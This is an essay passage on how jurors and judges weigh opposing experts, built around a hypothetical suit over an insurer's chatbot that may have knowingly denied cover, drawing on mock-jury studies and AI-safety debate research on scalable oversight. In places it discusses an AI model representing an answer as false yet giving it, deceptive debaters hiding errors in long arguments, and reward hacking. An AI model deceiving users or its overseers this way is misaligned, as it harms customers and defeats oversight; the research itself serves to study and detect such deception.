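Before deliberation, jurors who had heard about the flaws still rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards they rated the stronger expert about 1.5 points higher, compared with 0.4 points among jurors who had heard only the personal attacks. Cross-examination apparently gave jurors an argument that became persuasive when they discussed it. An experiment that collected verdicts immediately after the testimony would have missed most of this effect.

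Of the 1,642 comments jurors made about the experts during deliberations, 80% concerned the substance of the evidence and 14% concerned matters such as credentials and pay. Yet the juries that talked more about credentials and pay were somewhat more likely to reach the right verdict. The researchers suggest that jurors who already favoured the sounder study used these points to win over others whom the science had not persuaded. The statistical support is weak, but the explanation is plausible. A juror who understands why the obedience test matters may still find it easier to persuade the others by mentioning that the insurer's expert has earned a lot of money from insurers.

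All this depends on a lawyer finding the flaw and explaining it, which lawyers may not do. *Making Science Clear in Court*, the Association for Psychological Science's overview of Kovera's research, describes an experiment in which attorneys read about an expert's study that was either sound or flawed. 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, regardless of its quality. Their plans for cross-examination rarely mentioned the flaws that threatened the study's conclusions, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as the design of the flawed ones. When attorneys challenge every study alike, jurors have no reason to take one challenge more seriously than another.

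In the same body of research, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not that a study had failed to measure what it was supposed to measure or that a psychological test was unreliable. A probe that measures something other than falsehood has the kind of flaw that cross-examination did not help jurors notice.

### Brain scans as a guide to probe evidence

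An expert on a model's internals will probably bring pictures, such as a grid of activations in which the numbers that indicate falsehood are colored red. A judge might worry that jurors will think such a picture directly shows a machine lying. Researchers raised the same worry about brain scans and have tested it thoroughly.

In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers found a science article more convincing when a picture of a brain accompanied it. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications of the version of the experiment that had produced the largest effect, with 1,971 people in total. Participants read a news article, with or without the picture, and rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 4, that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. When the researchers pooled their results with the original ones,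 the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment.

*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) reports four experiments in which mock jurors judged defendants who argued that a disorder had affected their mental state. Adding brain images to an expert's spoken neuroscience testimony did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or judgments of blame. Aono, Yaffe and Kober reviewed the research in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (2019) and also concluded that images have no special persuasive power.

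In *Fooled By the Brain*, Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) found no effect of brain images in four experiments, but found one in a fifth, where people could compare a brain image directly with other ways of showing the same kind of data. Opposing experts could accidentally create that situation at trial if one showed the jury a brightly colored map of the model and the other showed a bar chart.

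Scientific language appears more persuasive than pictures. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people rated explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience raised people's satisfaction with bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* reports that the bad explanations in the original research merely restated the finding in other words. An expert could similarly tell a jury that the chatbot denied cover "because its denial features were active in the later layers", which sounds like a cause but may only redescribe the denial.

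The evidence on lie detection, which is closest to the insurer case, is less reassuring. *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study in which McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) gave 330 students a two-page account of a murder trial. In one version, an expert reported that frontal areas of the defendant's brain were more active when he denied the killings than when he answered other questions truthfully. Of the students who read this version, 76% considered him guilty, compared with between 47% and 53% of those who read about a polygraph, a scan of facial temperature, or no lie detection.

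The scan evidence consisted of words, so a picture cannot explain the result. Being told that a machine had detected the lie in the defendant's brain seems to have been enough. Probes are easy to describe in a similar way and are already often called "lie detectors". Aono and colleagues left lie-detection studies out of their review, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover this use.

McCabe, Castel and Rhodes also tested a version in which the expert warned that the technology was unreliable. Guilty judgments then fell to about the level found without the scan. If the result carries over to probes, clearly stating their limits could remove most of their excess influence. But this was a single experiment with students who read a summary, and the warning came from the expert witness. The customer's expert has little incentive to volunteer such a warning, and jurors may discount one from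 the insurer's expert because the insurer is paying him.

Researchers have only begun to test how jurors respond to AI. *Hypothetical Courtroom* gave participants short accounts of a trial involving a psychopathic defendant and varied, among other things, whether the expert witness had used AI. AI was the expert's tool in that study, not the subject of the testimony, so brain-scan lie detection remains a closer analogue for testimony about what a model represented.

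### Juries in real trials

Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues filmed the deliberations of 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where jurors can submit questions to witnesses during the trial. According to Hans's summary of the findings, jurors put 257 questions to experts. Only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis of the expert's conclusions.

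Jurors showed the same interest in substance when they deliberated. They talked about the experts' credentials, but they also tried to work out whether the experts were right. Jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

This looks quite different from the PCB experiment, in which jurors who were lost in the technical language sided with the expert who had better credentials. Part of the difference may come from using jurors' questions as the measure. Lawyers present an expert's credentials at length before the testimony begins, so jurors have little reason to ask about them and may still be giving them weight. But the videos also support the more favourable view of jurors, and the student juries behaved similarly, devoting 80% of their comments about the experts to substance.

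Jurors who pay attention to the substance can still fail to reach the right verdict. The student juries discussed the science at length, but only 13 of 32 agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. No comparable count is possible for the Arizona juries, because nobody knows which of their verdicts were correct.

Hans notes that jurors describe scientific, technical and economic evidence as among the hardest parts of their task, particularly when it involves statistics. *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) reviews two sets of interviews that revealed misunderstandings. Jurors who decided an injury case involving toxicology and epidemiology had not fully understood it, and jurors in an asbestos case had misunderstood how asbestosis, a lung disease, develops. The other evidence suggests that jurors judge both the expert and the testimony rather than only one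 of them, which matches the title of Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Hans's 2003 article on how jurors evaluate experts, *Judging the Messenger and the Message*.

The asbestos case shows how such a mistake can happen. Several workers sued, and some were much sicker than others. Their expert testified that asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury awarded damages on the assumption that every worker would become as ill as the sickest. An opposing expert could have corrected that assumption, although in Levett and Kovera's experiment an opposing expert made jurors distrust sound evidence. Opposing experts may help jurors when they supply a missing fact but not when they dispute a method.

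Richard Lempert studied this asbestos trial and twelve other complex ones that scholars or journalists had investigated closely. He judged eleven of the thirteen verdicts highly or moderately defensible, and traced the problems in the other two mainly to the lawyers' strategy and confusing verdict forms. In a groundwater pollution case, the jurors asked the judge what a question on the form meant and received a confusing answer. They then gave inconsistent replies, and the verdict was overturned as a result. The insurer case carries the same danger, because after days of testimony about the model, jurors could easily answer the verdict form's question about what the insurer knew as if it were about what the model knew.

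Lempert also found that jurors can sometimes reach a sensible verdict without mastering the science. In a trade secrets case, the chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors, yet he considered all but one of their preferred verdicts sensible, because a fair result did not require a chemist's understanding. Similarly, jurors in the insurer case would need to know whether a probe could misclassify caution or obedience as falsehood, and whether anyone had checked, but not how the probe combines activations.

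A jury also has more knowledge to draw on than a typical juror. Hans and colleagues recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware and formed them into 60 juries of eight. The juries watched a video of a criminal trial that turned on mitochondrial DNA, which most of the jurors had never heard of. The jurors understood the evidence better after deliberating, and those with less formal education gained the most. Seventy-seven of the 480 had moderate or substantial work experience in science or mathematics. At that rate, about three in four randomly chosen juries of eight would include at least one such person.

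Cooper and colleagues note that jurors in long trials are less likely to have a college education or specialised knowledge, because courts excuse people in some professions and lawyers use their challenges to remove others who know the subject. A juror who sounds knowledgeable can also mislead the rest. For example, a software developer who has never examined a model's activations might speak confidently about them, and the other jurors would have no way to test those claims.

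### The beliefs jurors bring with them

Most jurors in the insurer case will never have heard of a probe, but many will have used a chatbot and formed a view of what it is. Some may see it as a sophisticated calculator that cannot know anything. Others may talk to one every day and find it natural to say it lied to them. Either view could affect how they judge the experts.

According to research that Hans reviews, jurors construct a story as the trial goes on, accept evidence that fits it and may disregard evidence that does not. The customer's lawyer will tell a story in which the insurer's machine lied to save money, while the insurer's lawyer will tell one in which software made a mistake. A juror who already believes that machines cannot lie has a reason to prefer the insurer's story before either expert testifies.

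Experiments on other topics suggest that scientific testimony may do little to correct such a starting point. In a 1979 study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read detailed accounts of two studies, only one of which found that executions deter crime. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and reading both studies increased the disagreement between the groups. Opposing experts on a chatbot's internals would give jurors a similar pair of findings.

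In research on climate change, people with greater scientific literacy were more biased in how they judged the evidence, so scientific knowledge does not reliably protect jurors from bias. A juror who works with technology could have stronger opinions about AI than the other jurors and be better at defending those opinions.

In a mock-jury study by Jason Schklar and Diamond, people's prior beliefs about laboratory error and tampering also affected how much weight they gave a DNA match. Hans and her colleagues found that jurors with more reservations about science understood the mitochondrial DNA evidence less accurately, while optimism about science made no difference. Those jurors may have paid less attention because they distrusted the evidence, or distrusted it because they found it confusing. People who fear AI may likewise struggle with evidence about it, but fear could affect their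 verdicts in either direction. They might doubt that anyone can understand such a system, or readily believe bad things about it.

### Judging whether a jury was right

Laboratory and courtroom research give different impressions of jurors partly because they measure different things. In an experiment, researchers can set the right answer in advance by giving one expert a better study. But they usually replace weeks of testimony with a video or a few pages of text, and often leave out deliberation. Either change could make jurors look worse. A student who reads two pages has little to go on except the expert's reputation, while a juror who listens to an expert for three days may start to notice evasive answers.

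A long trial could also make it harder for jurors to notice the decisive flaw in an expert's evidence. Opposing experts often disagree about many things at once, and the flaw may come up for only ten minutes in a week of testimony, whereas in most experiments it is one of the few facts jurors receive.

Studies of real trials are realistic, but they have no known correct verdict to compare with the jury's. Judges asked how they would have decided the same cases usually agree with the jury, about as often in complex cases as in simple ones, but a judge and a jury can make the same mistake. Lempert's ratings depend on one scholar's view of what was defensible. Interviews rely on jurors' memories and on their willingness to admit that they were confused or impressed by a title. Even counting verdicts is difficult. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* points out that most commercial services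 that report verdicts depend on accounts from the lawyers in the case, so the reported verdicts can be a misleading sample.

Researchers could combine the advantages of both approaches to study evidence about AI. They could train one model to give false answers that it represents as false, and another to make honest mistakes, so that they knew the truth about each. Mock juries would then hear opposing experts testify about one of the models. The more impressive witness would present the better-supported finding in some trials, and the less impressive witness would present it in others. After the juries deliberated, the researchers would count how often juries reached the right verdict under each arrangement.

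Such an experiment would have to be large, because each jury produces only one verdict. If a change in the testimony raised the share of juries reaching the right verdict from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 97 juries in each of two conditions, or nearly 1,200 people in juries of six, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Salerno and colleagues had 16 juries in each condition, so they could reliably detect only a difference of about 50 percentage points or more.

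## When two opposing experts help a layperson find the truth

Mock-jury experiments suggest that an opposing expert often makes jurors more suspicious without making them more accurate. There is still a serious case for leaving the dispute to the parties, because each side has a reason to look for what the other would rather hide. A listener who knows nothing about the subject may therefore end up with all the facts. Economists have worked out when this happens, and AI researchers have tested the same arrangement on questions whose answers they already knew.

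### Why competition can bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) sets out the standard version of the argument, in which advocates can withhold facts but cannot invent them.

Suppose a laboratory ran three tests on the customer's probe and recorded each result in a signed document. The probe passed the test for obedience and the comparison with randomised copies of the model, but failed on reworded versions of the customer's question. The customer wants the jury to believe the probe passed as many tests as possible, and the insurer wants the opposite.

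If the insurer alone had the documents, it would show the jury the one failed test and withhold the other results. A credulous jury would conclude that the probe was worthless. A sceptical jury that knew three tests had been run would ask why it had seen only one result, and would infer that the probe had passed the other two. That inference would be correct, because the insurer would have shown any other failures. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that such a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need a second advocate.

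Few jurors will reason this way about tests they have only just heard of. But if the customer has the same documents, she will show the two passes and the insurer will show the failure. The jury then sees everything without having to think about anyone's motives. More generally, let t be the true number of passes and e the jury's estimate:

- If e is lower than t, the customer gains by proving t.
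- If e is higher than t, the insurer gains by proving t.
- Only when e = t does neither side gain by producing another document.

As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the principle, everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, some advocate wants it known.

The argument assumes that the two sides want opposite things, that both have the documents, and that the jury can check what a document proves. The insurer case mostly satisfies the first assumption, since the insurer pays whatever the customer wins. But if both experts have relied on probes, neither will be eager to tell the jury how often probes fail on new kinds of lies.

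Equal access to the evidence is less likely. If the insurer ran a test on its own machines and the probe passed, the customer cannot show jurors a result she has never seen, and jurors who don't know about the test have no reason to be suspicious of the insurer's silence.

The biggest difficulty is that jurors cannot check the point on which the experts disagree. They can confirm that a report gives a probe's score as 0.98, but not that the score measures falsehood rather than caution. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give solving algebraic equations as a case where the most convincing answer is always the most accurate one. Anyone can test a proposed solution by putting the numbers back into the equations, but jurors have no comparable way to check what a probe's score means.

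### Biased jurors and rival interpretations

Jurors may also arrive with opinions about AI and fail to notice that each side has picked its evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that leans one way from the start and treats the parties' selected evidence as a random sample. In the model, this jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

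When each side shows only the test results that favour it, the two selections can cancel out. Suppose a fair test of the chatbot favours the customer 70% of the time, and each side runs 100 tests. The customer shows 70 results and the insurer shows 30, so jurors who count them get the right proportion. But if the insurer can afford 300 tests while the customer still runs 100, the insurer will show 90, and the customer's share falls to 70 out of 160, or 44%.

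Counting also requires everyone to read a result the same way. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), *Adversarial Decision-Making*, both sides have the same evidence and offer rival interpretations of it, which is closer to a dispute about a probe. If the court could rank the interpretations perfectly, each side would have to offer the best-supported one, because any exaggeration would lose to a claim that fitted the evidence better. When the court makes mistakes, exaggeration starts to pay. The customer's chance of winning is:

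L_C^λ / (L_C^λ + L_I^λ)

L_C and L_I measure how well the customer's and the insurer's interpretations fit the evidence, and λ measures how well the court can tell which one fits better. If one interpretation fits three times as well as the other, it wins half the time when λ is 0, 75% of the time when λ is 1, and 96% of the time when λ is 3.

Suppose the experts disagree about what share of its wrong denials the chatbot represented as false, and the best reading of the evidence is 40%. The insurer's expert says 30%. The customer's expert says 90%, which fits the evidence a third as well as 30% does. When λ is 1, the customer's expert wins a quarter of the time, so the average finding is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45%. She usually loses, but her exaggeration moves the average finding away from the truth and in her client's favour.

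Froeb and colleagues find a similar bias when both sides choose their claims strategically. It favours the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation, and it disappears as the evidence grows or the court gets better at comparing the two interpretations. The case for relying on opposing experts therefore depends heavily on λ, which is how well a layperson who has heard both sides can tell which is better supported.

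### Debates with a known answer

AI safety research offers some evidence on this. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do, provided that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In an early experiment, two programs competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

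*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that looks more like a trial. Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. Many of the people arguing were competitive debaters. They could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decide when to stop. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

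Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and in 74% of the 96 sessions with a single expert. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges were not just reading it for themselves. Single experts who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. A jury could face a similar risk if it hears only the insurer's expert because the customer cannot afford one.

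Many of the remaining mistakes would be familiar to a trial lawyer. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Judges were also overconfident, and were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time after the debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments.

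Two experiments published in October 2026 are less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

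The judges' accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount after debate, but it began below 50%, so more than half of the rise would have occurred even if the debate had left them guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges, and with that number, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The evidence is stronger when these judges are combined with others who read a debate before a group discussion. Together they were right 61.3% of the time, which is better than chance but well below the 2023 result.

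The group discussions did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence did better, at 65.3%, but a jury that must be unanimous cannot decide that way. The discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, so they are weak evidence about a jury that deliberates for days.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could defeat the better case. Their 369 participants read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a persuasive trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval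 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. That could matter at trial, where the plaintiff normally goes first. But the study used only four stories and kept the same speaking order within each, so the gap may exist because some stories were easier. A more useful finding for lawyers is that participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that directing jurors to such evidence would help.

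Three advantages may explain why the 2023 judges did so much better: they could ask questions, they had skilled human debaters, and they could trust every highlighted quotation. Milgrom and Roberts' argument depends on that kind of trust, and it was justified here because a debater could choose which passages to reveal but could not fake one. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the quotations contributed.

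*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges and, according to Carro and colleagues, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Experts in a trial should easily meet that condition, but a large gap in ability also creates problems. Elasky and colleagues describe research from 2025 that compared four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate, but the rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

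An extra round of argument may partly make up for a judge's weakness. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a deliberately weakened AI judge given an answer, a criticism and a reply was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge given only the answer and the criticism. A court could likewise let the customer's expert testify again to answer the insurer's expert.

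### Errors that nobody can find

Debate also has a weakness that better debaters may not fix. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how people arguing for wrong answers to physics questions learned to build long arguments that contained a mistake somewhere. Their opponents knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

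A dishonest debater can start with a claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts it, builds on it, and repeats the process. Eventually the argument contains enough false claims to support almost anything, but the debater may not know which claims are false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is the product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano use this argument because its structure is easy to see, and they don't think it would fool a judge.

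In the insurer case, suppose the analysis by the customer's expert has 200 steps, from labelling the examples to setting the threshold, and one of them contains a fatal error. The insurer's expert is sure the conclusion is wrong but does not know why, and the trial leaves time to examine ten steps. If he picks them at random, he has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, the jury sees ten steps pass inspection, as it would if the analysis were sound. After seeing this, a juror who began with even odds that the analysis was sound should put the probability that it is sound at 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

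Even if the analysis is sound, the insurer's expert can say that an argument this long must contain a mistake somewhere, and the customer's expert can't go through all 200 steps to prove him wrong. Barnes and Christiano note that specialists can be justifiably 90% confident in a view without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Part of their confidence may come from experience, which is hard to present to a jury.

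*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy for arguments with hidden mistakes. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A prover who doesn't know where the mistake in her own argument lies cannot reliably do this, so the estimator can win without finding the mistake.

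In providing this protection, the method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can win only with an argument whose conclusion would survive small changes in the probabilities of its parts, a condition the researchers call stability. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error.

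No court uses this procedure, and its guarantees hold on average over many debates. But the idea behind it suits the burden of proof. If a slight change to any one of many uncertain steps would invalidate the customer's finding, a judge or jury has reason to doubt the finding even if nobody can identify the faulty step.

A test of the whole analysis, such as the comparison with randomised copies of the model, can also reveal an error without showing where it is. The jury can understand the result without following all 200 steps.

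### From the experiments to the courtroom

The 2023 debate judges also learned the correct answer after each debate, so they could find out which arguments had misled them and do better next time. Jurors usually decide one such case and never learn whether they were right. Court judges may hear many cases, but they don't learn the answer either.

Experts in a lawsuit also have different incentives from those in the experiments. Researchers assigned the sides in the experiments, whereas each party to a lawsuit chooses and pays its own expert, and may have passed over several who disagreed with its position. Exactly one of the two answers in the experiments was correct, but in a lawsuit both experts may be wrong, or the science may not yet support any answer. The judges in the experiments had to pick one of the two answers, while undecided jurors can decide by the burden of proof.

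Courts have some advantages of their own. Experts testify under oath, lawyers can question them for hours, and discovery can produce documents that neither expert would have volunteered. The nearest thing to a verified quotation is a fact that both sides accept, such as the version of the model, the wording of the prompt or the score that a test produced. Jurors can rely on these facts in the way the 2023 judges relied on the highlighted passages, but they have no similar support when the experts interpret the score.

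The experiments also do not compare opposing advocates with a neutral expert, the comparison that matters most to a judge deciding whether to appoint one. They mainly compare two opposing advocates with a single advocate who is wrong half the time. A court-appointed expert would also speak alone, but would have no assigned side and might be right far more often. The 10-point advantage for debate in 2023 therefore does not show that two party experts would serve a jury better than one neutral. An experiment could test this by adding a third group of judges who hear from someone with access to the story and no side to defend.

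## Making the parties' experts easier to judge

Before appointing a neutral, a judge can change how the parties' own experts present their dispute. The judge can learn the technology, have the experts write down where they disagree, narrow the disagreement to a few questions, hear the experts together, and give jurors materials to use while they deliberate. The order matters because experts can't usefully question each other until they agree on which points are in dispute.

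### Teaching the judge the technology

In a tutorial, the parties explain the technology to the judge before any ruling that depends on it. According to Hans, judges in patent cases use tutorials routinely, and the parties usually arrange them. In the insurer case, each expert might take an hour to explain activations and probes while the judge asks questions. The parties should agree beforehand that nothing said in the session counts as evidence. Most judges will need the help. Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology.

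A few studies suggest that tutorials help people understand statistics and scientific causation. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, made a video for jurors in patent trials, and a small study found that it greatly increased their knowledge. But some patent lawyers objected that it favored the patent office and might bias jurors, and courts don't seem to use it routinely.

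A tutorial on probes could be slanted just as easily. If the customer's expert calls her probe a "lie detector" throughout, the judge will have absorbed her conclusion before hearing any evidence for it. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing on plain terms, such as "the probe's score", and having both experts approve the same slides.

Judges can also prepare by reading Baker and Hobart's guide to AI. It is new in Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), which the Federal Judicial Center distributes in print to federal judges. Baker and Hobart wrote mainly for judges deciding whether to admit or rely on an AI system's output, such as a facial-recognition match. But a probe is itself a small AI system that a party offers as evidence, so many of their questions work well if the judge asks them about the probe instead of the chatbot:

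- What did its developer train it to identify?
- What are its false positive and false negative rates, and how do they relate to this case?
- Does it perform as well in real use as it did in the laboratory?
- Has anyone shown that it works in the context for which the party offers it?

Baker and Hobart suggest that an expert who cannot credibly answer such questions may not be qualified to testify about the system. They also doubt that trade secrets justify withholding an algorithm even from the court, because judges can issue protective orders. That could help a judge who wants both experts to have the same access.

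One of their examples prepares a judge well for the dispute over caution and falsehood. Stanford researchers built a program that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays and appeared to outperform doctors. Outside reviewers found that it sometimes raised its score when it detected that a portable machine had taken the image. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are already in bed, so the use of one suggested that the patient was ill but showed nothing about the lungs. A probe meant to detect falsehood would make the same kind of mistake if it responded to an insurer's cautious instructions.

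The guide is much less useful once both experts have answered these questions and still disagree. Its discussion of explainability covers neither probes nor rival explanations that fit the same results. It describes a principle from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that an explanation should accurately reflect how the system produced its output, but it gives no method for testing whether an explanation does so. Baker and Hobart also tell judges to ask what mechanism could help a jury understand the technology, but they don't recommend one.

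### Writing down what the experts dispute

A judge can next ask the experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. English civil courts can order both the meeting and the statement under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Lawyers normally stay away, nobody may refer to the discussion at trial unless the parties agree, and the experts' agreement binds the parties only if they accept it. The Federal Court of Australia can also order experts to confer and record their differences, and its guidance forbids them to follow instructions to avoid agreement. American federal judges have no equivalent rule, but they can use pretrial conferences under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 16 to narrow the issues and encourage the parties to agree on facts.

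A short statement in the insurer case might begin with three agreed points:

1. Both experts examined the same version of the chatbot, with the same standing instructions and policy documents, and the customer's original conversation.
2. Each ran the other's analysis and got the same numbers. The probe scored the denial of cover above the threshold that the customer's expert had fixed in advance.
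3. A high score shows at most that the activations contained information that the answer was false. It does not show that the model used this information.

It would then set out three disputed points:

| Disputed point | Customer's expert | Insurer's expert | Test that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score track falsehood or caution? | Cautious but true answers to general-knowledge questions scored low. | Nobody has tested cautious, true answers about insurance. | Score 200 denials of cover that were correct under the policy. |
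| Did the model use the information when it denied cover? | Weakening the pattern that the probe reads turned the denial into a correct answer in most reruns. | The same change made the chatbot promise cover that policies exclude. | Look for a change that reverses wrong denials and leaves correct ones alone. |
| How often would the probe flag an honest mistake? | About 5% of the time, judging by tests on other models. | Nobody knows for this chatbot. | Train a copy of the model to make honest mistakes about policies, then count the flags. |

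The last column is the most useful, because it may let the experts settle a point before trial. Correct denials should score about as high as the wrong one if the probe tracks caution, and lower if it tracks falsehood. The statement leaves out whether the insurer "knew" anything, since that is a legal question.

Support for joint statements comes mainly from judges and lawyers who have used them. But the experts may agree only on trivial points, or describe their disagreement too vaguely to help anyone. If both experts rely on probes, they may also leave out weaknesses that their methods share.

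A forceful expert can also push the other into a concession. In the English case *Jones v Kaney*, a psychologist had diagnosed an injured man with post-traumatic stress disorder. On the facts the courts assumed, she then signed a joint statement, drafted by the opposing expert, saying he did not have it and had been deceitful. She later said the statement did not reflect what she had agreed in their telephone call, and that she had felt under some pressure. The man settled for much less than he had hoped, and in 2011 the UK Supreme Court held he could sue her. A judge can lower this risk by having each expert write their own side of the table and giving both a few days to reread the statement before signing.

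### Choosing a few questions

The joint statement may still contain more disputes than a jury can handle. The judge can drop those that could not affect the verdict and turn the rest into a short list of questions. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 49, a judge can have jurors answer specific written questions, either instead of a general verdict or alongside one. In the insurer case, they might be:

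1. Is it more likely than not that the probe's score reflected falsehood and not caution? If not, set the probe aside and consider the other evidence.
2. If so, is it more likely than not that the model used this information when it denied cover?
3. Taking all the evidence together, has the customer shown that the insurer knew the denial was false, or was reckless about whether it was true?

The last question keeps what the model represented separate from what the insurer knew. The instruction after the first question allows for other proof, such as internal emails.

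Splitting a finding into separate questions can change the result, though. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the score reflected falsehood and, if it did, a 60% chance that the model used the information. She would answer yes to both questions, but the probability that both are true is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If the customer's claim requires both, the judge should combine the first two questions into one.

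There is little research on whether written questions improve verdicts. Hans describes Avani Mehta Sood's survey about criminal trials, in which most respondents, including judges and lawyers, thought that specific questions would help jurors understand and apply the law. The survey did not test jurors' performance. A common worry is that the judge who writes the questions gains influence over the answers. Jurors asked whether the chatbot "lied" might well answer differently from jurors asked what the probe's score reflected.

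### Hearing the experts together

In an ordinary trial, the customer's expert might testify a week before the insurer's. With concurrent evidence, which lawyers often call "hot-tubbing", they testify together after the other witnesses have finished. Both take the oath, and the judge takes them through the disputed points in the joint statement. On each point, the experts give their views, comment on each other's and may ask each other questions. The lawyers then cross-examine them, and the judge may summarise the two positions and ask the experts to correct the summary.

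This format suits a dispute about a probe because each expert can immediately challenge the other's answer. If the insurer's expert says caution explains the score, the customer's expert can ask why cautious, true answers scored low. A lawyer might not think of that question or understand the reply.

Australian courts and tribunals developed the procedure. In a 2005 evaluation published by the country's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, tribunal members generally reported that concurrent evidence made the experts' opinions easier to compare and helped them reach a decision. In England, Hazel Genn's 2012 interim evaluation of a Manchester pilot was also broadly positive about the time saved and the quality of the evidence, but it covered only a few cases. In 2016, the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, found broad support for the procedure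 among judges, lawyers and experts and recommended wider use.

These evaluations show that people who use concurrent evidence tend to like it. Nobody knew the right answer in the cases studied, so the evaluations can't show whether it leads to more correct decisions. A judge may leave a clear and lively session feeling more certain without being more accurate. The judges in the 2023 debate experiment could also question both debaters, and they were still overconfident.

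The main objection to concurrent evidence is that a confident expert may dominate. Gary Edmond, an Australian legal scholar, has argued that its supporters rely on an idealised picture of how scientists behave and have little evidence that it reduces bias. A professor who has testified fifty times may interrupt, answer questions meant for someone else and make a younger opponent sound unsure. In a field as small as interpretability, the younger expert may also hold back in the hope of working with the professor one day.

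A judge can limit this by giving each expert equal time, alternating who speaks first and collecting written answers beforehand. Conventional testimony has a similar problem, since a skilled cross-examiner can make a sound expert look foolish. An expert may also find it harder to bluff another expert than a lawyer.

### What changes when a jury is listening

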